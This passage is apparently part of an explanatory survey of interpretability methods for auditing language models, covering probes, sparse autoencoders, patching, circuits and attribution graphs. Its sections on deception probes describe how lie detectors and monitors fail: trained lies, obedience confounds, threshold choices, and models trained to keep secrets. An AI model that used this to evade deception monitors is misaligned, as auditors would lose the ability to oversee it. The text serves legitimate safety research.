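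*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a control task with one fixed tag per word is unlike language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. Later work still uses the idea of a control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled counterparts.

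A selective probe can still detect information that the model doesn't use, as the probe for x₁ does. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) created such a case in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. They then probed the models for tense on new sentences, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe was right 82.8% of the time in one typical model and 82.9% in a model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

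Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represented each word before training on the task began. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63% but was still nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training. They also built an artificial task similar to the toy network. A model had to classify whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and the letter c appeared at random later in the strings. A probe could detect whether a string contained a c well above chance, even though the task didn't require this information.

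Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use directly, by removing a property and seeing whether the model got worse. They trained a linear probe with weights w and deleted its direction from each activation h:

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

After this step w · h′ is zero, so that probe gets no information from h′. They trained another probe on what remained, deleted its direction too, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Deleting directions can hurt the model's performance regardless of what they encode, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The model was BERT, which predicts words in a sentence, and its predictions were right about 94% of the time before any deletion.

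| Property removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT evidently relied on parts of speech. A probe could also find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues studied six properties and found no correlation between how well a probe detected a property and how much removing it hurt BERT's predictions. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase result alone shows that a high probe score doesn't mean the model uses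 the information.

BERT may still use phrase boundaries, because the deletion affected only the last stage of processing and earlier layers might already have used the information. When the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A finding that a model does not use some information therefore applies only to the layer tested and the way the model was run.

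Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, attributed the problem to the probe being separate from the model, so that its score does not depend on what the model does next with its activations. Sometimes a probe does find information the model uses, as in the experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues on singular and plural subjects. Belinkov recommends using probes for relative claims, such as which layer makes a property easier to extract, and intervening on the model to test whether it uses that property. This advice still applies to language models. Joshi and colleagues list among the field's recurring problems that a probe can score highly even when steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour.

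### Probes for truth

A probe that could detect whether a model believes what it is writing would be very valuable to an auditor, unlike one that detects parts of speech. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and companies. The probes also did well on subjects left out of their training, which suggested that they had detected something general.

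Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B, an open model from Meta. The probes were right 81–83% of the time on scientific facts. When they negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy dropped to 37–41%, which is worse than chance. This would happen if the probes mostly detected whether "earth", "orbits" and "sun" belong together, and "doesn't" had little effect on their output. Adding negated statements about companies to the probes' training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%.

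They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to give them opposite answers by minimising

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises answers that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. But a probe that returns 0.97 for every sentence without a "not" and 0.03 for every sentence with one has a loss of 0.0009, whether or not the sentences are true. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to remove this difference. In Levinstein and Herrmann's replication, the adjustment failed and most of the probes learned to detect negation. Their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest score the method allows.

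Better data might fix both failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection would remain. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and those tend to be easy to verify and widely believed. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would score just as well on them as a probe that detects truth. The two probes would differ on statements that the model knows to be true and people do not, which are the ones an auditor would most want the probe for. The method without labels doesn't help, because the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also add up to 1.

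Even a probe that was always right about the world might not detect what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a person who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but they are not the uncle's opinions, and he keeps investing according to his own. Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs at all, which they consider largely an empirical question.

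### Do learned dictionaries avoid the problem?

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so it cannot memorise a researcher's answers. But its features can still look meaningful for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models. They replaced each model's weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, which left a network that had learned nothing and made useless predictions.

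They trained sparse autoencoders on the real and the randomised networks, generated automated descriptions of the features, and scored each description by how well it predicted the feature's activations. In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the randomised networks as for the real ones. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. *SAEBench* (2025) made a similar comparison on one Pythia model and found only a slight advantage for the trained version.

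One likely reason is that text already has a lot of structure, which even a random network preserves. If the network's activations still show which word it has just read, an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday", and the description "the word Tuesday" will predict that feature well. Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they counted how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts, while in the randomised networks they still responded to only one or a few. Dictionaries of trained models therefore do capture something learned in training, but the usual description score can't show which features reflect it.

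If a dictionary's features matched real concepts, a classifier built from them might be expected to work better on unfamiliar data than a probe would. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, using test data that differed from the training data. The dictionary features did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

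Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoder features either, even in difficult conditions where they had expected one. The features helped them spot spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simpler methods did too. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team wrote that promising results disappeared each time they tried hard to find a strong baseline, and that they had really wanted sparse autoencoders to win.

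These comparisons all concern concepts that someone had already named and labelled, which favours probes. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that dictionaries are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. An auditor who has no incident to explain can use a dictionary to look for signs that a model represents something odd, then build a probe for it or intervene on it.

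### When a correlation is enough

A monitor can be useful even if it relies on information the model doesn't use. In the toy network, unit A predicts the output correctly 95% of the time, so a monitor could use it for as long as x₁ and x₂ keep agreeing. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), written at the UK AI Security Institute, makes a similar point about lie detectors. It distinguishes a "weak hope", that a detector will be one useful tool among several even if it responds only to something correlated with lying, from a "strong hope", that the detector will support confident claims about what a model believes.

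There is decent evidence for the weak hope. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, but were over 90% accurate on larger models trained to reason. By repeatedly deleting the direction a probe had found, as Elazar and colleagues had done, they found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that revealed deception. A model seems unlikely to need all of them to deceive, so many are probably like unit A.

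*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that a monitor can detect falsification without access to its cause. The researchers recorded Gemini models working as agents, replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed the second model's activations for signs that the agent had falsified something. The probe had no access to Gemini's activations, so it could not have detected Gemini's intentions. It still reached an AUROC of 0.979, which means that a randomly chosen positive example would get a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one about 98% of the time.

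A high AUROC is not enough for a working alarm, though. The probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to wrongly flag 1%. An agent may take many turns to finish a job, and at the 2% setting, 50 neutral turns would produce one false alarm on average.

The choice of threshold can also distort published results. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the probe scored each response by averaging across its tokens. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on one of the original tests fell from 96% to 73.2%.

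### When the data shift

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ agreed on 95% of inputs during an audit but agree on only half after release. Unit A is then no better than chance as a monitor, while unit B is still always right. During the audit, unit B would have been only slightly more accurate than unit A, so the accuracy figures could not have shown how badly unit A would fail. An auditor who had flipped both units would have known not to rely on unit A.

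Recent deception probes have failed in a similar way. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed to flag the false statements, especially when true and false answers appeared under the same character's instructions. The researchers count these statements as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant, and because users see the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a character. One could object that an actor isn't lying, so a probe that follows the character's beliefs has made no mistake.

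Their other tests do not depend on that choice. In one, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one in square brackets, "[11]", so a probe that tracked obedience would rank the wrong answer above the correct one. Another test used misleading examples to make false answers more likely than true ones. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests of this kind. Many had been trained on data in which honest answers were also obedient or likely ones, so the data did not distinguish honesty from these other properties.

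Deception may not be a single property that one probe can detect. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by only 0.032 with one general-purpose probe, but by 0.108 when they matched probes to types of deception after seeing the results. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception they are worried about and build a probe for each. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false, which a probe for falsehood isn't designed to catch.

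The most important shift for an audit is from models told to lie to models that learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues studied the second kind by training Qwen models to keep secrets. Some always assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The models' written reasoning mentioned the secret, which is some evidence that they were lying and not just repeating a learned phrase. The researchers found little such evidence for most earlier test models of this type, so results from those models, good or bad, are hard to interpret.

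The researchers scored detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly cleared, where 50% is chance. A probe like the one from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 85% on lies the model was prompted to tell but 52% on lies it was trained to tell. A new probe, which reads the activations when the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 81% to 65%. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 82%, though it had an advantage because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

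The failures seem to have had different causes. When the researchers used instructions instead of training to make the model keep the user's gender secret, the older probe was close to chance, so it apparently could not detect that kind of lie. The new probe scored 85% in the same test, which suggests that training had changed something it relied on. The older probe's AUROC on trained lies was still 0.75, so it tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold chosen on ordinary conversations no longer separated them.

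Someone monitoring a common failure can notice when a probe stops working, because new labelled examples keep coming in. An auditor looking for a hidden goal in a capable model has no confirmed examples to check the probe against, so they need another reason to think its readings will stay correlated with lying. One such reason would be evidence that the model cannot lie without the activity the probe measures, but high accuracy on past examples doesn't show this. Even with that evidence, further training might give the model another way to lie.

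The stress tests did lead to a better probe. After finding that obedience was skewing the other probes' results, von Klinski and colleagues trained a new one on simple facts, including true answers that broke the instructions. It passed all three of their tests and did best overall on the characters. But they could only correct for a confusion they had already thought of.

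## What do interventions on a model's internals reveal?

In the toy network, flipping each unit once showed which units the output depended on. Language models are harder to test this way because the researcher has to choose a replacement for an activation's natural value, and that choice can change the result.

### Removing a component

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a component. Suppose a unit u equals 9 when a request is harmful and 11 when it is harmless. A later layer computes a refusal score r = 10 − u, and the model refuses if r is above zero. On a harmful request, r is 1 and the model refuses. The three common kinds of ablation then give three different results:

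| Ablation | New value of u | Refusal score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 | Much stronger refusal |
| Mean (average over both kinds of request) | 10 | 0 | Borderline |
| Resampled (value from a harmless request) | 11 | −1 | Compliance |

In normal use, u is never zero, and the later layer depends on its usual level of about 10, so zero ablation alone would mislead a researcher into concluding that u suppresses refusal. Mean ablation keeps that level and removes only the variation between inputs. Resampled ablation also keeps u within its natural range, and lets the researcher choose how the two inputs differ. Causal scrubbing, a way of testing a whole proposed mechanism, uses resampling for this reason.

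### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching shows which activations carry the difference between two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". To find where the model stores the landmark, a researcher also runs the model on "The Louvre is in", copies activations from one run into the other, one component at a time, and measures how the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. To find where the model stores the language of the prompt, the researcher would replace the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

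Patching can't find anything the two prompts have in common. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching will not detect the components that make the model answer with a country.

Researchers usually report the result as a score:

patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The "clean" run shows the behaviour of interest, the "corrupted" run does not, and the "patched" run is the corrupted run with some clean activations copied in. Suppose the measure is the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris", and it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The patching score is then (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, which means that the copied activations restored three quarters of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. A score of 0 would mean that they had no effect, and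 a score of 1 that they fully restored the clean result.

The score of 0.75 isn't the component's share of the mechanism, because the scores of different components need not add up to 1. Suppose a model refuses only if it detects both a dangerous chemical and the absence of a fictional story. The clean prompt has both properties and the corrupted prompt has neither. Patching in either signal alone gives a score of 0, because the other is still missing. If either signal were enough for a refusal, each would score 1, and the scores would add up to 2.

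Copying activations in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, reverses the pattern. Corrupting either signal alone stops the refusal if the model needs both, but changes nothing if one is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat the two directions as different tests. Copying clean activations in shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying corrupted ones in shows what is necessary to maintain it. Both results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested.

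*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the measure or the way the prompt is corrupted could lead to different interpretations of the same model. It recommends replacing words with similar ones, as in the Louvre example, rather than adding random noise.

### Path patching and steering

Patching a component also changes everything that depends on it. If patching A changes the output C, A may affect C directly or through another component B. Path patching tests these routes separately by passing A's new value along one route and its original value along the others.

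Steering tests whether a direction can push behaviour one way or the other. The researcher adds a direction v to an activation h at some strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to a model's activations. If that direction is the average difference between the model's activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers, adding a positive multiple might produce more refusals and a negative multiple fewer. Auditors have also used steering to reduce a model's recognition that it is being tested. However, the model may not use such a direction when it isn't being steered, and the average effect can hide differences between inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that the effect of steering varies widely between inputs, and that on some it fails or has unintended consequences.

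### Building a circuit in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used these tests to build what was then the most detailed account of how a language model performs a natural task. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 in favor of the right name.

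The researchers worked backwards from the output, using path patching to replace each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. For three heads in the last layers, this sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary". These heads attended most to "Mary", and the researchers suspected that the heads, which they called Name Movers, copied whatever name they attended to. To check, they calculated what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

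Next they asked why the Name Movers attended to "Mary" rather than "John". Using path patching, they found four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. By patching the inputs to those four, they found earlier heads that detect the repetition. In outline, the model finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice and copies the other.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and covers 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the other heads, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But they left the feed-forward networks intact, so the 26 heads weren't doing the task by themselves. The percentage may also depend on the kind of ablation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites a study by Miller and colleagues which found that such scores are sensitive to this choice, making them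 hard to compare between papers.

### Parts that take over for each other

Wang and colleagues then removed all the Name Movers at once, and to their surprise the circuit's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. Other heads, which do not normally copy the name to the output, did so instead. They selected the eight most influential of these heads and called them Backup Name Movers. They suspected that GPT-2 had learned this redundancy because its training randomly switched off parts of the network.

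Removing an important component can have little effect on a model's output because backup components compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of what a removed component had contributed. At that rate, removing an attention head that normally adds 2.0 to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 0.6. An auditor who removes a suspicious component and sees little change therefore can't conclude that the model wasn't using it.

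Redundancy also undermines the 87% figure. If a model contains two complete mechanisms and either is enough, a circuit with just one of them could reproduce its behaviour perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compared their average performance F:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The difference was small when the researchers chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. When they searched for the K that made the difference largest, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original preference. Evidently, some heads outside the circuit could also do much of the task. The researchers reported the large difference as a failure of their circuit, and the sets of heads that caused it usually had no obvious interpretation.

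### Circuits made of features

An attention head can do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit of heads may be hard to interpret on a new task. Sparse feature circuits use features from sparse autoencoders as the parts instead. Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced them in 2024 in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They take the catalogue of features active on a prompt and estimate what would happen to the output if each feature took its value from a contrasting prompt. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they approximate:

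change in output ≈ gradient × (new feature strength − old feature strength)

The gradient measures how fast the output changes as the feature changes. If a feature has strength 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, and the gradient is 0.4, its estimated effect is 0.4 × (0 − 3) = −1.2. The researchers keep the features with large effects and estimate the connections between them in a similar way. They also include separate error terms for whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

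One experiment used a classifier that was meant to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely heavily on gender. The researchers read the labels of the features in its circuit and ablated those that seemed to be about gender. The classifier then became much more accurate on biographies without this correlation. This is encouraging for auditing because the researchers could separate the intended cause from the superficial one without first collecting examples in which the two disagree. They did need to know which causes were legitimate, and the labels had to be roughly right.

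### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers extended this approach to a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output on one prompt.

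The researchers first build a substitute for the model. A sparse autoencoder only rewrites activations, but a transcoder predicts what a feed-forward network will output from what goes into it, using a few active features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already built circuits from transcoders in 2024. Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones:

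a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the activation entering layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) lists the feature strengths. JumpReLU switches off any feature whose input is below a threshold. W and D are learned matrices, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of the layer's feed-forward network. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average.

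The best substitute for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, although the test left out the easiest predictions. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part of each output as an "error node" and take the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected substitute then matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, but it could still reach that output by a different mechanism.

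An arrow between two features in the graph has a simple meaning:

contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and connects with weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so the "Texas" feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error node contributes 0.3, the "Austin" feature receives 3.5 in total.

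Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows with the least total influence on the output. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. In one example, stronger pruning cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered a measure of its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

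The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on that model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Its graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

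The results of other tests matched the graph only roughly. When the model adds 36 + 59, one group of features tracks the last digit of the answer and another its approximate size. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself when working out the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

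Larger comparisons also gave mixed results. A feature's influence on another feature in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. Changes to the substitute model and to the original had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged over later layers. Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic, because the researchers hold certain activations fixed while they intervene. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's output the most important check.

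*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that attribution graphs gave its authors satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are among the successes, and even in those the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, has since published replications and extensions by researchers at several organisations.

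Some of the failures occur on tasks that matter to auditors. When Claude refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the refusal. On a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature that was active on option B, but not how the model identified B as the right answer. That step depended on attention, which the method takes as given.

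A cause is also hard to find when it is the absence of something. Claude has features that promote declining to answer, and other features suppress these when Claude recognises a name. To explain why Claude made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why the declining features were off, but the graph normally shows only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found the declining features by comparing prompts about a known person and an unknown one.

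The substitute can also simplify the model's mechanism. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating one another. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read, but the graph is wrong about those steps if the original model goes through them. Ameisen and colleagues noted that the method could also use neurons, an option that is more attractive now that neurons look more readable.

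### Activations that never occur naturally

All these interventions assume that the altered model still works roughly as it normally does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that interventions often create activations unlike any the model would produce by itself. Some of the experiments on Claude multiplied features' strengths by up to 15.

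That isn't always a problem, because later layers may ignore the unnatural part. The harmful case is one in which the change triggers a mechanism the model doesn't otherwise use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can create an illusion when researchers patch one direction instead of a whole activation. A small network illustrates the problem:

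h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output y always equals x, and information about x reaches y only through h₃. We can run the network with x = 1 and patch in a value from a run with x = 3, but only along the direction in which h₁ and h₂ increase equally. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 in the original run and 3 in the other, so the patch adds 1 to each. This gives h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and h₃ = 1, so y = 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

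The patch produces exactly the output that changing x would, but it does so by using the information in h₁ to activate a dormant pathway through h₂. h₁ has no connection to the output, and h₂ is always zero in normal use. The result therefore gives the false impression that the network stores x in the patched direction. Patching h₁ or h₂ separately has no effect, which exposes the illusion.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also applies to explanations that most people would accept, and that the illusions found in real models resulted from how Makelov's team had trained and tested its directions. Makelov and colleagues had written that patching a direction can be informative if there is additional evidence that the model uses it. Researchers still dispute how common the illusion is, but the arithmetic shows that a successful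 patch doesn't rule it out. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) responded to the wider problem by building cases in which the researchers knew which interventions were misleading, so that they could score methods for detecting them.

### Which methods find the right parts?

Until recently, researchers mostly tested each new method in their own way. *MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on the same tasks and models. One part tests how well methods find circuits. It scores circuits of different sizes with the same kind of ratio as the patching score, comparing each circuit with the full model and an empty circuit.

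The best methods either estimated the importance of connections from gradients or learned which connections to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition on the benchmark and reports the gap between a circuit and the full model, where 0 is perfect and random circuits score about 0.7. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the best earlier methods had already reached 0.03, and combining several methods or removing unstable connections reached 0.02. On difficult science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, the best method scored only 0.18, and refinements that had helped on other tasks made the result worse. No method did best on every task and measure.

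The benchmark's other part tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular variable, such as which continent a city is in. The benchmark patches the features the method identifies between prompts and measures the percentage of the time that the output changes as it should. The table shows this percentage averaged across layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The last row comes from the competition.

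| Units patched | Continent of a city | Answer to a multiple-choice question | Carried digit in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53 | 77 | 35 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 80 | 38 |
| Selected single dimensions | 68 | 86 | 47 |
| Directions found by distributed alignment search | 75 | 94 | 54 |
| Non-linear version of that search | 83 | 95 | not submitted |

Distributed alignment search learns which directions to patch from examples in which the researcher already knows how the output should change. It beat sparse autoencoder features on most tasks, and those features were no better than the activation's own dimensions. Probing researchers had also found autoencoders disappointing, but this test was causal. However, alignment search requires the auditor to start with a hypothesis about the variable.

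The highest scores call for the most caution. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method can find almost any variable, even one that isn't in the model, just as a powerful probe can compute a property itself instead of reading it from the model. The benchmark also judges a patch by its effect on the output, so it could miss the illusion described above, where the output was also correct.

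A circuit can score well while combining two separate mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed examples of two tasks that a model handles in different ways, and existing methods returned a single circuit for the mixture. The researchers propose sorting examples by how the model processes them before looking for circuits. An auditor who collects a hundred refusals may face the same problem, since the model may have refused for several unrelated reasons.

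### Finding a location is not finding a mechanism

An auditor who has found where a model stores a false belief may still not know where to edit the model to correct it. Before 2023, researchers had located facts by patching, which meant adding noise to a prompt and checking which clean activations restored the right answer. They then edited the weights around the layers where this worked best. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared patching results with the success of edits at many different layers and found almost no relationship. Editing often worked well in layers where patching suggested that the model did not store the fact.

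Patching shows which activations are enough to restore an answer in a particular run, while editing shows which weights can be changed to make the model produce a new one. Because an edit elsewhere in the model may override the old fact, patching can correctly identify how a model recalls a fact and still be a poor guide to where to change it. For the same reason, a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stored the fact at the edited layer.

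*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) demonstrated a more basic limit by applying the methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, a computer chip whose workings engineers already understand completely. The researchers treated three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, as the chip's behaviours. They removed each transistor in turn and checked which games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, so a researcher might have called one of these a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

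The label would have correctly described the effect of removing the transistors in those three games, but it would not have explained what the transistors do. They perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only one of the games happened to need. Knowing the effect of every removal didn't reveal how the chip adds numbers or runs a program.

Better controls help only partly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends comparing the effect of ablating a proposed circuit with that of ablating random components of the same size, and checking whether ablating the circuit also affects other behaviours. These checks would rule out the transistors whose removal stopped every game, but the "*Donkey Kong* transistors" would pass unless someone tested more games.

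Wang and colleagues went further with GPT-2 by testing what the heads did as well as what happened without them. On their account, the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, so repeating both names should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gave away the drink, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers admit that someone could have found this weakness without knowing about the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes the altered sentences.

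## How does causal scrubbing test a proposed mechanism, and what can it not settle?

Wang and colleagues chose the tests for their GPT-2 circuit by hand, so a reader has to judge whether those tests were hard enough. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, introduced a procedure in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) that derives the tests from the hypothesis. Any hypothesis about a mechanism implies that many changes inside the model should not affect its behavior. If a unit matters only because it records whether a request is harmful, replacing its activation on one harmful request with its activation on another should make no difference. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run, and measures whether the model still behaves as before.

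### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

The researcher first writes the model as a graph G. Its nodes are computations, such as attention heads, and its arrows show which computations feed into which. Each node of a second graph, the interpretation I, has a meaning that a person can state, such as "the request is harmful". The researcher matches each node of I to a node of G. Wherever I has an arrow, G must have one between the matching nodes. Under the hypothesis, any unmatched node of G is unimportant.

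The hypothesis only has to imply which inputs are equivalent at each node of I. If two inputs give a node the same value, the activations that correspond to that node should be interchangeable. The researcher does not have to specify how an activation encodes the value.

Suppose a small model receives requests that are either harmful or harmless and either fictional or not, with all four combinations equally common. Unit A is 1 for harmful requests, and unit B is 1 for fictional ones. Unit D is 1 when A is 1 and B is 0, and the model then refuses. The model is always right, because it should refuse harmful requests unless they are fictional. In the correct interpretation, A stands for "harmful", B for "fictional" and D for "harmful and not fictional".

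The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a reference input at random and note the right answer. For a harmful piece of fiction, it is to comply.
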